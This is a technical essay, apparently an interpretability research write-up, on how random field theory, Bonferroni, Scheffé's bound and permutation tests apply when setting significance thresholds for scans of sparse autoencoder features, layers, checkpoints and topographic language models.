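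### Features as points on a sphere

The activations themselves supply a distance. Take feature $j$'s activations across the prompts, subtract their mean, and divide by the length of the resulting vector. This gives a unit vector $v_j$ with one coordinate per prompt, which is a point on a sphere of radius 1. If the labels have nothing to do with any feature, they act as random noise, and with enough prompts the test statistic is approximately

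$$T_j = v_j \cdot \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard normal values, one per prompt. The correlation between $T_i$ and $T_j$ is then $v_i \cdot v_j$. This is the cosine of the angle between the two points, and it is also the correlation between the two features' activations.

Geneticists rely on the same equality when they test many DNA markers against one trait. *Multiple testing correction in linear mixed models* (Joo, Hormozdiari and colleagues, 2016) derives it for unrelated individuals. Under a model that allows for relatives, the equality did not hold, and the discrepancy grew with the heritability of the trait. Prompts written from a shared template may cause a similar problem, since they aren't independent observations either.

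On the sphere, similar features lie close together whatever their numbers. Two features with a correlation of 0.95 are 18 degrees apart, two with a correlation of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, and unrelated ones are at right angles. This looks like the space that the list lacked, and the random field formula does apply to it. But the features are isolated points on the sphere, with nothing between them. The Euler characteristic of a set of isolated points is simply the number of points, so above the threshold it is the number of features that pass. Its expected value is

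$$E[\chi_u] = M\,(1-\Phi(u))$$

In the general formula $\sum_d R_d\,\rho_d(u)$, the zero-dimensional size $R_0$ is now $M$, and every other size is zero because points have no length, area or volume. Setting the sum equal to 0.05 for 16,384 features gives $u = 4.52$, the Bonferroni threshold. Kuriki, Takemura and Taylor (2021), in *The volume-of-tube method for Gaussian random fields with inhomogeneous variance*, prove that a closely related method also becomes Bonferroni when applied to a finite set of points.

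The correlations no longer appear in the formula. With the quadruplicate features, the four exact copies are the same point, so the formula counts 4,096 points and gives a threshold of 4.22, almost exactly the correct 4.21. If the copies instead have a correlation of 0.999, they are separate points, so the count returns to 16,384 and the threshold rises to 4.52, although the tests have hardly changed.

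Kuriki and colleagues also derive the error in this approximation, which depends on the closest pair of points. Two statistics can both exceed $u$ only if their average does, and the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.5 and a threshold of 4.52, the average would have to reach 5.2 of its standard deviations. That is only 3% as likely as one feature passing the threshold, so Bonferroni double-counts very little for such a pair, though it double-counts almost everything for near-copies.

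### What voxels have and features lack

The same argument does not reduce random field theory to Bonferroni for a brain image, which is also a finite set of points, because imaging researchers join neighbouring voxels. *Topological inference for EEG and MEG* (Kilner and Friston, 2010) gives the classical rule for the Euler characteristic of a surface as corners plus faces minus edges. Four pixels in a square, each joined to its neighbours, have four corners, one face and four edges, for a total of 1. Without the joins, they would count as 4. In the smoothed image of 100 × 100 pixels, an average false region covers about 15 pixels, and joining them turns 15 false finds into one. Joining voxels is justified only if the voxel grid approximates a continuous field well, which *Precise FWER Control for Gaussian Related Fields* (2023) lists among the premises of the traditional method.

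Kilner and Friston explain how to count resels on a curved surface such as the scalp, and their recipe shows exactly what a feature list is missing. They replace each location's coordinates with its normalised residuals, the noise left over in each observation, scaled to a vector of length 1. This is almost the same construction as $v_j$. They then divide the surface into triangles with neighbouring locations at the corners, and add up the triangles' areas in the new space:

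$$R = \frac{1}{4\ln 2}\sum_{\text{triangles}} \text{area}$$

The squared distance between two neighbours in this space is $2(1-\rho)$, so high correlations give small triangles and few resels. The formula doesn't use the original coordinates, so inflating the folded surface of the brain into a ball doesn't change the resel count, as long as the same points remain neighbours.

Features therefore have the vectors that the recipe needs, but they lack the list of triangles because an SAE does not determine which features are neighbours.

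### Filling the gaps

One could try to connect the points on the sphere by drawing curves or surfaces through them. The *volume-of-tubes formula* gives the threshold for the resulting set.

The noise vector $\xi$ has a random direction, and feature $j$ passes the threshold when that direction falls inside a circular cap around $v_j$. The FWER is the chance that the direction falls inside at least one cap. For isolated points whose caps don't overlap, the areas add up, which gives the Bonferroni bound again, while for a curve the caps merge into a tube.

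Harold Hotelling solved the problem of the tube's size in 1939, to test terms in nonlinear regression. Loader (2018), in *The Volume-of-Tubes Formula*, illustrates the result in the plane. All points within a distance $r$ of a curve of length $L$ cover an area of

$$2rL + \pi r^2$$

The first term is the length times the width of the tube, and the second is the area of the two half-discs at its ends. Bends in the curve make no difference unless the tube runs into itself. Hermann Weyl extended the formula to surfaces and higher dimensions in the same year. According to *The tube method for the moment index in projection pursuit* (2007), Knowles and Siegmund, and Sun, later connected the tube's volume to the largest value of a Gaussian random field. Takemura and Kuriki then proved that the tube method is a special case of the Euler characteristic approach. The tube formula therefore applies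 random field theory to any smooth set on a sphere, whether or not the set comes from an image.

Filling the gaps between features adds points that stand for weighted mixtures of features, which the scan was not meant to test. The largest statistic over the filled set is at least as large as the largest over the features alone, so the exact threshold can rise but not fall. Filling the gaps therefore helps only if the tube formula's lower count of tests reduces the threshold by more than the added points raise it.

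For two features this is easy to check. Join them with the shortest arc on the sphere, of length $\theta$ in radians. The expected Euler characteristic above the threshold is

$$\frac{\theta}{2\pi}\,e^{-u^2/2} + (1-\Phi(u))$$

compared with $2(1-\Phi(u))$ for two separate points. At a threshold of 4.52 the arc wins if $\theta$ is below 0.53, or about 30 degrees, which means a correlation above 0.86. This is the same correlation that adjacent pixels needed before smoothing gave any advantage over Bonferroni.

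Above that level, the reduction in the effective test count is modest. A pair with a correlation of 0.95 counts as 1.6 tests instead of two. If the dictionary contained 1,000 such pairs and no other close neighbours, the count would fall from 16,384 to about 16,000, which would lower the threshold by less than 0.01.

### Scheffé's bound

Taken to its limit, gap-filling covers every direction in the space that the features span. This has an exact solution, which the statistician Henry Scheffé found in the 1950s. If the vectors $v_j$ span $k$ dimensions, the largest statistic over all directions in that space is the length of the noise vector's projection onto it. The square of that length has a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, so

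$$u = \sqrt{\chi^2_{k,\,0.95}}$$

is a threshold with an FWER of 5% for any set of features in the space, however many there are. The bound is two-sided, because every direction has an opposite. It also assumes a known noise variance. Berk and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, give the version for an estimated variance, which replaces the chi-squared value with $k$ times a value from the F distribution.

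The formula does not depend on the number of features, which would help with a dictionary of millions, but the threshold grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}$. The two-sided Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features is 4.67. Scheffé's bound is 4.59 for 12 dimensions and 4.73 for 13, so it is lower than Bonferroni's only if the features' activations span at most 12 dimensions.

A real scan will almost never meet that condition. SAE features are sparse by design, and 13 features that each activate on a different single prompt span 13 dimensions. With 200 prompts, the features can span up to 199 dimensions, where the bound is 15.3. A scan of 13 or fewer prompts always meets the condition, but that is far too few prompts to treat the noise variance as known.

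Scheffé's bound is wasteful in high dimensions because 16,384 points leave most of the sphere empty. Zhang (2013), in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*, takes the number of points into account. For $p$ statistics that span $d$ dimensions, with both numbers large, the largest absolute value under pure noise is at most about

$$\sqrt{d\left(1-p^{-2/(d-1)}\right)}$$

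The next table compares the two results for 16,384 features. Zhang's figures give the typical size of the largest statistic rather than a 5% threshold, and they are rough in the first rows, where the dimension is small.

| Dimensions spanned | Scheffé threshold (two-sided) | Zhang's bound on the typical largest statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.33 | 2.23 |
| 12 | 4.59 | 3.15 |
| 13 | 4.73 | 3.23 |
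| 50 | 8.22 | 4.04 |
| 199 | 15.26 | 4.31 |
| No limit | – | 4.41 |

Zhang's bound is close to $\sqrt{d}$, as with Scheffé, when $d$ is much smaller than $\log p$, and approaches $\sqrt{2\log p}$, the usual figure for independent tests, when $d$ is much larger. The natural logarithm of 16,384 is 9.7, so a limit on the dimension makes a large difference only if it is around ten or less. At 199 dimensions, the bound is within 0.1 of its value with no limit on the dimension.

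Correlation is still useful, but counting dimensions is a poor way to measure it. In Zhang's example, all pairs of statistics have the same high correlation. The statistics span as many dimensions as there are statistics, but their largest value stays small because they vary almost together.

### Maps and lobes

Some of the feature maps that interpretability researchers draw look a lot like brain maps. The best-known example is the "lobes" of Li and colleagues. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut each into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features activated in the same block. They then used these records to compute a similarity for each pair of features, and divided the features into two or three groups by spectral clustering, a method for finding groups with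 strong links inside them and weak links between them. They did not use the features' directions in this step.

They then plotted the directions in two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep nearby points close together. The groups occupied different regions. One group contained features that activate on code and mathematics, and the rest covered ordinary English. With three groups, the English features split roughly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

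To rule out chance, Li and colleagues compared the groups with a second clustering based on directions alone. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. So features that activate together tend to point in similar directions. Li and colleagues call their brain analogy playful and don't explain why the structure forms.

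But neither test measures smoothness. With 16,000 features, even a weak average association can be a huge number of standard deviations from chance. A resel count depends on how strongly each feature correlates with its immediate neighbours, and two features in the same lobe may be almost uncorrelated. The number of lobes can't replace a resel count either, because the researchers chose that number when they ran the clustering.

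Later work offers an explanation for this kind of clustering that counts against using such maps to set thresholds. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. Words that occur together ended up with similar directions, because "December" in a passage then helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

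All these runs used the same text, so any two words occurred together equally often in each run. Tests of each word's presence against a label, and the correlations between those tests, would also have been the same. Only the map changed, so any resel count based on distances in the map would have changed too.

A map of feature directions can also miss real correlations. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports on SAEs trained on models of single-cell biology, with 4,608 features in 1,152 dimensions. The researchers plotted the feature directions with UMAP, another flattening algorithm, and got structureless clouds. The average cosine between two directions was 0.0007. When they instead linked features that activate together, they found clear modules. Co-activation is what matters for setting a threshold, because the correlation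 between two tests depends on the features' activations, not directly on their directions.

Small groups of features may have more structure. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search in the larger Gemma-2-9B for clusters whose activity fills a triangle or a similar simple shape. Thirteen clusters, of 4 to 26 features each, were tested in detail, but three random clusters also passed the geometric screen. Even if all 13 are real, they contain at most 338 features, too few to change the threshold for a whole dictionary.

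### What a map would need

Flattening data into a map distorts distances. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which itself uses UMAP, notes that the algorithm doesn't preserve global structure and makes data look evenly dense when they aren't. Many researchers use such maps only for orientation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal ideation, uses UMAP for qualitative exploration.

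Stretched distances on a map do no harm to a resel count, because Kilner and Friston's method takes distances from the data instead. The count is harmed when the map makes neighbours of unrelated features. Any two-dimensional map of Li and colleagues' cloud of directions has to do this for some features, because the cloud varies along many axes. In layer 12, the first two principal axes hold only about 8% of the total variance for the first 100.

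A researcher who wanted to try anyway could build the map from activations without looking at the behaviour labels. Berk and colleagues point out that choices made without the outcome variable don't invalidate a later test. Sorting by the statistic doesn't meet this condition, because the statistic is computed using the labels. The researcher would then divide the map into triangles, compute the correlations along their edges from the prompts used in the scan, and apply the recipe.

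Suppose the map is a grid of 128 × 128 features and neighbours have an average correlation of 0.3. The FWHM is then 1.4 steps, and the one-sided random-field threshold is about 4.87, well above Bonferroni's 4.52. For the two thresholds to match, neighbours would again need an average correlation of about 0.86. A map with more dimensions would make this harder, because each feature would have more neighbours that need to reach that correlation. The researcher could instead join only the features that are close enough and count each of the rest as one full test. The reduction in the effective number of tests would then depend on how many near-copies the dictionary contains.

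A literature search for resels applied to neurons or SAE features found only papers on brain imaging and statistics, such as the guide to SPM by Ostwald and colleagues. A few language models, such as *Topoformer* (2025), have units with a built-in spatial layout, but ordinary models and SAEs do not.

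## Where models do offer a smooth search space

Some scans of a model run one test at each point in a natural order, such as every layer, token position, training checkpoint or steering strength. Random field theory improves on Bonferroni for these scans if the noise in the statistics is smooth along that order, with a FWHM of about three steps or more. Brain recordings are often much smoother than that. Kilner and Friston analysed magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which track the magnetic fields around the head over time. The FWHM was between 8 and 18 steps in every direction, partly because they had smoothed the data first.

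### Layers and token positions

A researcher might project a model's activations onto a "deception" direction at each of 32 layers and 200 token positions, and compare deceptive prompts with honest ones. This gives a grid of 6,400 statistics. Residual connections make the statistics vary smoothly across layers, because each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. The vector after layer 15 is therefore mostly the vector after layer 14.

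Assume a FWHM of 4 layers and 3 tokens. The grid then has

$$R = \frac{32}{4}\times\frac{200}{3} \approx 533$$

resels, and the one-sided threshold with edge terms is 4.25. Bonferroni for 6,400 tests gives 4.32. The gain is slight because the two widths multiply to 12, and the break-even product is about 9.

Even these widths imply a correlation of 0.92 between neighbouring layers, which is plausible, and 0.86 between neighbouring tokens, which is much less so. Attention carries information between positions, but a name, a comma and a marker that opens the user's turn have different functions. Positions also don't line up across prompts. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) used 1,520 sentences written on a single template, each with the same number of words, and the token counts still varied by one or two.

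Fortunately, the researcher can drop the assumption about tokens. Treat each position as a separate line of 32 layers, 8 FWHM long, and add up the 200 lines:

$$E[\chi_u] = 200\,\big[\,8\,\rho_1(u) + \rho_0(u)\,\big]$$

The threshold is then 4.26, so the layers alone provide nearly all of the gain.

| Treatment of the grid | One-sided threshold |
|---|---|
| Layers and tokens joined, FWHM 4 and 3 | 4.25 |
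| Layers joined, tokens separate | 4.26 |
| Bonferroni | 4.32 |
| Layers and tokens joined, FWHM 4 and 1 | 4.51 |

Published layer profiles are a poor guide to the FWHM of the noise because they mostly show real effects. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports one test for every second layer of Gemma-9B. The F statistic falls from 311 at layer 16 to 73 at layer 18, then rises to 458 at layer 20. These values are far too large to be noise, so the changes between layers reflect the signal. To estimate the FWHM of the noise, researchers can subtract each group's mean from the activations and correlate the residuals between neighbouring layers, which needs no extra data.

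When the search covers only layers, a FWHM of 4 lowers the threshold for 32 tests from 2.96 to 2.76. Researchers can also do without this adjustment for smoothness. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) runs a separate permutation test at each layer, applies an FDR correction, and accepts a result only if it has the same direction in all four models tested.

### Checkpoints and steering strengths

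Training changes a network's weights in small steps, so a neuron tested on the same prompts at two nearby checkpoints should give similar statistics. The weakest assumption is that this smoothness is uniform, because networks change quickly early in training and sometimes abruptly later. A threshold for peak height can account for uneven smoothness if the resel count adds up local correlations, as Kilner and Friston's does, and if checkpoints are spaced closely enough where the network changes quickly.

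This kind of order can help a feature scan because each feature has its own line of tests. Suppose a scan covers 16,384 features at 20 checkpoints, using the same SAE throughout so that feature 500 means the same direction each time. Bonferroni for all 327,680 tests gives a threshold of 5.12. If the FWHM is 10 checkpoints, each line is 2 FWHM long, and summing over the lines gives a threshold of 4.94. Each feature's 20 tests count as about eight independent tests. The method treats different features as unrelated, so it doesn't require a map of how the dictionary's features relate to each other.

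Sweeps over steering strength are smooth because the network's output probabilities are continuous functions of its activations. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gradually moved activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

However, many steering experiments grade written answers. If the researcher samples fresh answers at each strength, each point has its own sampling noise, and the noise FWHM can shrink below one step even when the effect is smooth. Reusing the random seed helps only partly, since one changed word can alter everything after it. A literature search found no measured noise FWHM for checkpoints or steering strengths.

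### Features that tile a quantity

Some groups of SAE features have a real order, because each feature covers one stretch of a continuous quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters in the current line. In a dictionary of 10 million features, they found ten that track this count. One activates between about 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and for most counts, two are active at once.

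Neighbouring features overlap too little for random field theory to help, even though the space looks smooth. In a simple example, ten features sit around a ring, each with a triangular response that falls to zero where its neighbours peak. Two are then active at any point, as in Haiku. If all points are equally common, neighbouring features have a correlation of only 0.12, against the 0.86 needed to beat Bonferroni. Features further apart have a slightly negative correlation, because when one is active the other is off. The ten features therefore amount to nearly ten separate tests. The real responses also widen as the count rises, so smoothness would be uneven.

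Bhalla and colleagues found the same difficulty in dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. They took three features each for colours, days and temperature, and tested which similarity measures recovered these groups. Correlation between activations failed. The best results came from measuring how often one feature is active when another is, and from a statistical model of which features activate together or exclude each other. Features can therefore relate to the same quantity without having the correlated activations that would allow a less strict correction for multiple tests.

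Their example of years shows that even the order can be ambiguous. Most of the SAEs learned features for the decade and features for the last digit, which activate every ten years. For a last-digit feature, 1987 is closer to 1977 than to 1988.

A larger dictionary may not make the search space smoother either. Smaller voxels make neighbours in an image more alike, but *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs trained on a toy circle can lower their loss by tiling it with latents that activate more rarely. If real dictionaries do the same, adding features would narrow the range each one covers rather than increase their overlap.

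Testing the quantity directly makes more sense. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions hold 95% of the variance among the averages. A researcher could project activations onto each of the 150 averages within that six-dimensional space. Scheffé's bound then gives a two-sided threshold of 3.55, compared with 3.59 for Bonferroni on 150 tests. This is one of the few cases in which Scheffé's bound is lower, though only slightly. The researcher also has to know in advance which quantity to look for.

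### Networks trained with a spatial layout

Neuroscientists have built language models in which every neuron has a position, in order to study why the brain groups similar neurons together. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, arranged the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward layer of a small GPT-2-style model on a 28 × 28 grid. During training they added a spatial loss to the usual penalty for wrong predictions:

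$$L_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \text{corr}(r, d)\big)$$

Here $r$ lists the correlations between pairs of neurons' activations, and $d$ lists the inverse distances between the same pairs. The loss is low when close pairs correlate more than distant ones. At each step they computed the loss on five small neighbourhoods per layer. They also shuffled the positions separately for each layer, because otherwise the model can achieve a low loss by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer.

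The loss rewards the right ordering of correlations but does not depend on their size. It could be as low with neighbours correlated at 0.3, and distant pairs proportionally less, as with neighbours at 0.9. So a well-trained layout can still be far too rough for random field theory.

Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with Moran's I, which compares each neuron's value with those of its eight neighbors. It is near 0 for a random arrangement and near 1 for a very smooth map. When they contrasted verbs with nouns, the map of t-statistics had a Moran's I of 0.48, compared with 0.11 for a model trained without the spatial loss and 0.96 for human brain data.

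These scores mix signal with noise, but a second experiment helps to separate them. The verb-noun map scored 0.80 with concrete words, such as "knit" and "rice", and 0.23 with abstract words, which produced little or no verb-noun clustering. If the abstract map is mostly noise and correlations follow a Gaussian curve, the noise has a FWHM of about 1.1 neurons. The random field threshold for one layer would then be 4.28, well above the Bonferroni threshold of 3.83. This rough estimate suggests that most of TopoLM's smoothness is in its responses to real distinctions.

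Smoothing the activations would raise the FWHM. Rathi and colleagues did this with a kernel two neurons wide, to imitate the coarse resolution of a brain scanner, and the verb-noun score rose to 0.81. The score of the model without a spatial loss also rose, from 0.11 to 0.60, so much of the smoothness in the smoothed maps comes from the kernel. After smoothing, each test is also of a weighted average of neighbouring neurons, which is harder to interpret if those neurons do different things.

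They used no random field correction for their own tests. To find neurons selective for language, they used a t-test to compare each neuron's responses to 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words, with an FDR correction at 5% across all layers. They built clusters by starting from the neuron with the highest t-statistic and repeatedly adding its most selective neighbour until no neighbour passed the corrected threshold. They discarded clusters of fewer than ten neurons. The FDR correction applies only to individual neurons, so the clusters have no error rate of their own.

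Layouts in other models also vary in strength. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) introduced TopoLoss, a different spatial loss for vision and language models. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested this loss by measuring how closely the 16 most active units for each class sit together on a 16 × 24 grid. At the strongest setting, these units were only 6.1% closer together than in an ordinary model, although the clusters had more causal effect on the output. *Beyond topography* (2025) found that maps in image classifiers become smoother as the weight on the spatial constraint increases. The resel count of such a network therefore depends partly on the weight chosen for training.

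Researchers can now add a layout to an existing model. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B so that all its layers share one continuous sheet, with no measurable loss of performance. But the method passes each layer's activations through a trained projection, so each position on the sheet holds a new mixture of the original neurons. The weakness for safety research is that a scan of the sheet covers the fine-tuned copy, and its results may not apply to the model people actually use.

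### Selecting neurons without a layout

Ordinary models can be scanned for language selectivity too, without using the neurons' positions. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave 18 language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They computed a t-statistic for every neuron at the output of every layer, ranked all the neurons in each model together, and kept a fixed top percentage. Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 such neurons, so the top 1% contains about 1,300.

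The evidence that these neurons matter comes from disabling them (ablation). In ten models, removing the top 0.125% lowered scores on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for removing the same number of random neurons. With the top 1% removed, the models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish, while most models still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing random neurons.

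This is strong evidence that the selected neurons matter for language. However, the random neurons were not matched for activation size, and disabling neurons with large activations might do more damage whatever they represent. The method was less reliable for other abilities. Ablating neurons selected for demanding reasoning had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and ablating those selected for understanding other people's beliefs did so in four. The belief test used only ten stories per condition, so chance could affect the ranking much more.

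The 131,072 neurons have one order, across layers, that the ranking does not use. Residual connections link each coordinate after one layer to the same coordinate after the next, so the scan consists of 4,096 lines of 32 layers. A FWHM of 4 layers lowers the threshold only from 4.94 to 4.92. A FWHM of 12 layers would lower it to 4.71, but would require a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring layers.

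### Testing clusters by permutation

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, produces a similar grid of electrodes and time points. Researchers often analyse it with a cluster-based permutation test, which *A unified framework for spatially resolved cortical activation analysis* (2026) traces to Maris and Oostenveld in 2007. In a typical example, *Sustained posterior negativity (SPN) elicited by brief (20 ms) symmetrical stimuli*, the researchers ran a test at every electrode and time point, kept those with p below 0.05, and joined adjacent ones into clusters, counting electrodes less than 35 mm apart as neighbours. They summed the test statistics in each cluster to get its mass. They then swapped the condition labels at random 5,000 times and recorded the largest cluster mass each time. A cluster in the original data is significant if its mass exceeds nearly all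 of these maxima.

Shuffling labels leaves the correlations between grid points intact, so the test needs no FWHM and no Gaussian curve. This avoids the assumptions that led to the high error rates Eklund and colleagues found for random field tests of cluster size. The test also suits weak but broad effects. On the grid of layers and tokens, a statistic of 3 at ten consecutive layers would fall below the threshold of 4.25 at every one, but together they could easily form a significant cluster. To avoid assuming anything about tokens, the researcher can join cells only along the layers.

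However, a significant cluster doesn't show where the effect is. The test controls the chance of reporting any cluster when there is no effect anywhere, and a real effect at one layer can merge with noise at the next. *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)* makes this point, citing Sassenhagen and Draschkow, and adds that the first threshold is arbitrary but strongly affects the result.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou applied the test across the layers of a language model, Phi-2. Half of their sentences ended in an impossible word, as in "The baker near the school bakes sunlight", and they trained a classifier at each of the 32 layers to detect these sentences. They computed a t-statistic for each layer from five cross-validation folds and used 1,000 random sign flips to test clusters of layers for significance. They found one cluster, from layer 18 to layer 30, with p < 0.01.

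That p-value is hard to accept. Flipping the sign of a whole fold preserves the correlation between layers, but five folds allow only 32 patterns of signs. The true pattern and its opposite give the same absolute cluster mass, so a valid two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. The test must have either flipped layers separately, which destroys the correlation, or left the true pattern out of the count. The effect itself is hardly in doubt. At layer 22 the classifier's score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.723 with a standard error of 0.014, which would be significant after Bonferroni correction for 32 layers if the folds were independent. The borders at layers 18 and 30 are much less certain.

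In a scan of features, the researcher can run the same test on each feature across layers or checkpoints. They shuffle the prompt labels repeatedly, record the largest cluster mass in any feature after each shuffle, and set the threshold from those maxima. A significant cluster identifies a feature that responds, but not the checkpoint at which it began to respond.

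## How much correlation and rare firing lower the count of tests

A scan of one layer has no natural order for random field theory to use. Its threshold can still be lower than Bonferroni's, because correlated features tend to pass by chance together and features that rarely fire (have an activation above zero) may be unable to pass at all. In the dictionaries researchers have measured, correlation seems to lower the count of tests only a little, and rare firing can lower it much more.

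### Clumps of false finds

Correlated features produce false finds in clumps, so the effective number of tests depends on clump size. David Aldous's *Poisson clumping heuristic* treats clumps as rare, independent events. If a clump contains $C$ false finds on average, a scan of $M$ features at level $p$ has $Mp/C$ clumps on average.

With $M_{\text{eff}}$ independent tests, each false find is its own clump and the average is $M_{\text{eff}}\,p$, so

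$$M_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{M}{C}$$

On a brain map, the Euler characteristic does this division by counting regions instead of voxels. A list of features has no regions, so we have to work out the clump size from the probability that features pass together.

The average clump size depends on whether we average over clumps or over false finds. If half of all clumps contain one feature and half contain nine, the average over clumps, $C$, is 5. The average over false finds is 8.2, because most false finds come from the large clumps. *Cluster size distributions of discrete random fields* (2026) avoids this bias toward large clusters on grids by assigning each cluster one root point, so that every cluster counts equally.

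For features, one can give each false find a share of $1/V$, where $V$ is the number of false finds in that scan. The shares then add up to 1 in every scan that has any. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that feature $j$ passes by chance, given that feature $i$ does. An average of $1/V$ is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of $V$, so at strict thresholds

$$M_{\text{eff}} \gtrsim \sum_i \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} q_{ij}}$$

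This is a lower limit on the count, so it would be unsafe to use in place of $M$ in a Bonferroni correction. It does show when correcting for correlation would make little difference. If each false positive among 16,384 features comes with fewer than 0.1 others on average, the count is at least 14,900, and correcting for correlation lowers the one-sided threshold by at most 0.02.

### How often two features pass together

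For a pair of features, the chance that at least one passes is $2p - pq$, so the pair counts as $2-q$ tests. The next table gives $q$ at a one-sided threshold of 4.5, close to the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features:

| Correlation | Chance that the second passes if the first does | Tests the pair counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.99 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 1.95 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 1.88 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 1.72 |
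| 0.95 | 45% | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 1.26 |

If two statistics have correlation $\rho$ and one has the value $x$, the other is normal with mean $\rho x$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At a correlation of 0.5, when one feature just reaches the threshold of 4.5, its partner has an expected value of 2.25 and must exceed that by 2.6 standard deviations to pass. Even if every feature had a partner correlated at 0.9, the 16,384 features would count as about 14,100 tests, and the threshold would fall only from 4.52 to 4.49.

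The dependence keeps weakening at higher thresholds. With a correlation of 0.9 and a threshold of 10, the second feature passes only 2% of the time when the first does. Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that this probability goes to zero for any two jointly normal variables with a correlation below 1. Variables with some heavier-tailed distributions stay dependent however high the threshold, so the result may not apply when a scan has few prompts and its statistics aren't close to normal.

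Berman showed a similar result for long sequences in 1964, as Li and Muirhead (2026) recount in *The Maximum of a Strongly Correlated Gaussian Process*. The largest of many correlated normal values follows the same limiting distribution as the largest of independent ones if correlations fade fast enough along the sequence. If they fade slowly enough, the limiting distribution is different.

The equivalent danger for features is a weak correlation that they all share. Longer conversations can cause one, for example, because they give every feature more chances to reach a high maximum. Suppose all 16,384 statistics correlate with each other at 0.3 as a result. When one feature is a false find, any other given feature has only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being one too, but there are 16,383 others, so about ten of them are also false finds on average. The threshold drops to 4.32, which corresponds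 to about 6,500 independent tests. At a shared correlation of 0.1, the threshold is 4.49.

Removing the shared influence would be better than relying on it for a lower threshold. If conversation length is the cause, adjusting for it removes 30% of the variance of each statistic, which raises the statistic of a real feature by about 20%. That helps more than lowering the threshold by 0.2.

### Measured correlations between features

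Most pairs of features seem to be only weakly related. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled 100 random pairs, measured how much more often the two features occurred together than chance would predict, and found that most pairs scored low. But some features are strongly correlated. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) computed correlations between the features of a standard SAE and picked out the highest. They then trained a different kind of SAE that arranges its features in groups. Features matching a correlated pair fell into the same group far more often than by chance, so these correlations are probably not just an accident of one dictionary.

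Sparsity may explain why most correlations are weak. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that real features are rarely independent. In their synthetic benchmark, each feature fires when an underlying normal variable exceeds a threshold. In this model, rare firing weakens correlation in the same way as a strict test threshold does. If two features each fire on 0.25% of tokens, a correlation of 0.5 between their underlying variables produces a correlation of only 0.07 between their firings.

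Several papers sort features into groups that fire together, but the number of groups can be a poor estimate of the effective number of tests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found 814 clusters of at least four features by linking the top 1% of pairs, ranked by how well one feature's firing predicts the other's. This rule links 1% of pairs however weakly they are related, so it could also produce clusters in a dictionary of nearly independent features.

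*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* finds that, in single-cell biology models, 6 to 12 co-activation modules per layer cover at least 96% of the active features. Only 32 of the 4,608 features fire at each position, so if two typical features fire together twice as often as chance predicts, their correlation is only 0.007. A module can therefore contain hundreds of features that count as separate tests, and counting each module as one test could make the total too low.

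### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide one feature into several. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) recounts that among Anthropic's early SAEs, a dictionary of 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, a dictionary of 4 million had two, and one of 34 million had eleven. The paper also found five coffee features in a single layer, with some overlap.

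Whether feature splitting lowers the effective count depends on how often the new features fire on the same texts. If the eleven San Francisco features each cover a different kind of text, they seldom fire together and count as eleven tests. They would count as roughly one only if they all fired on the same texts with similar strength.

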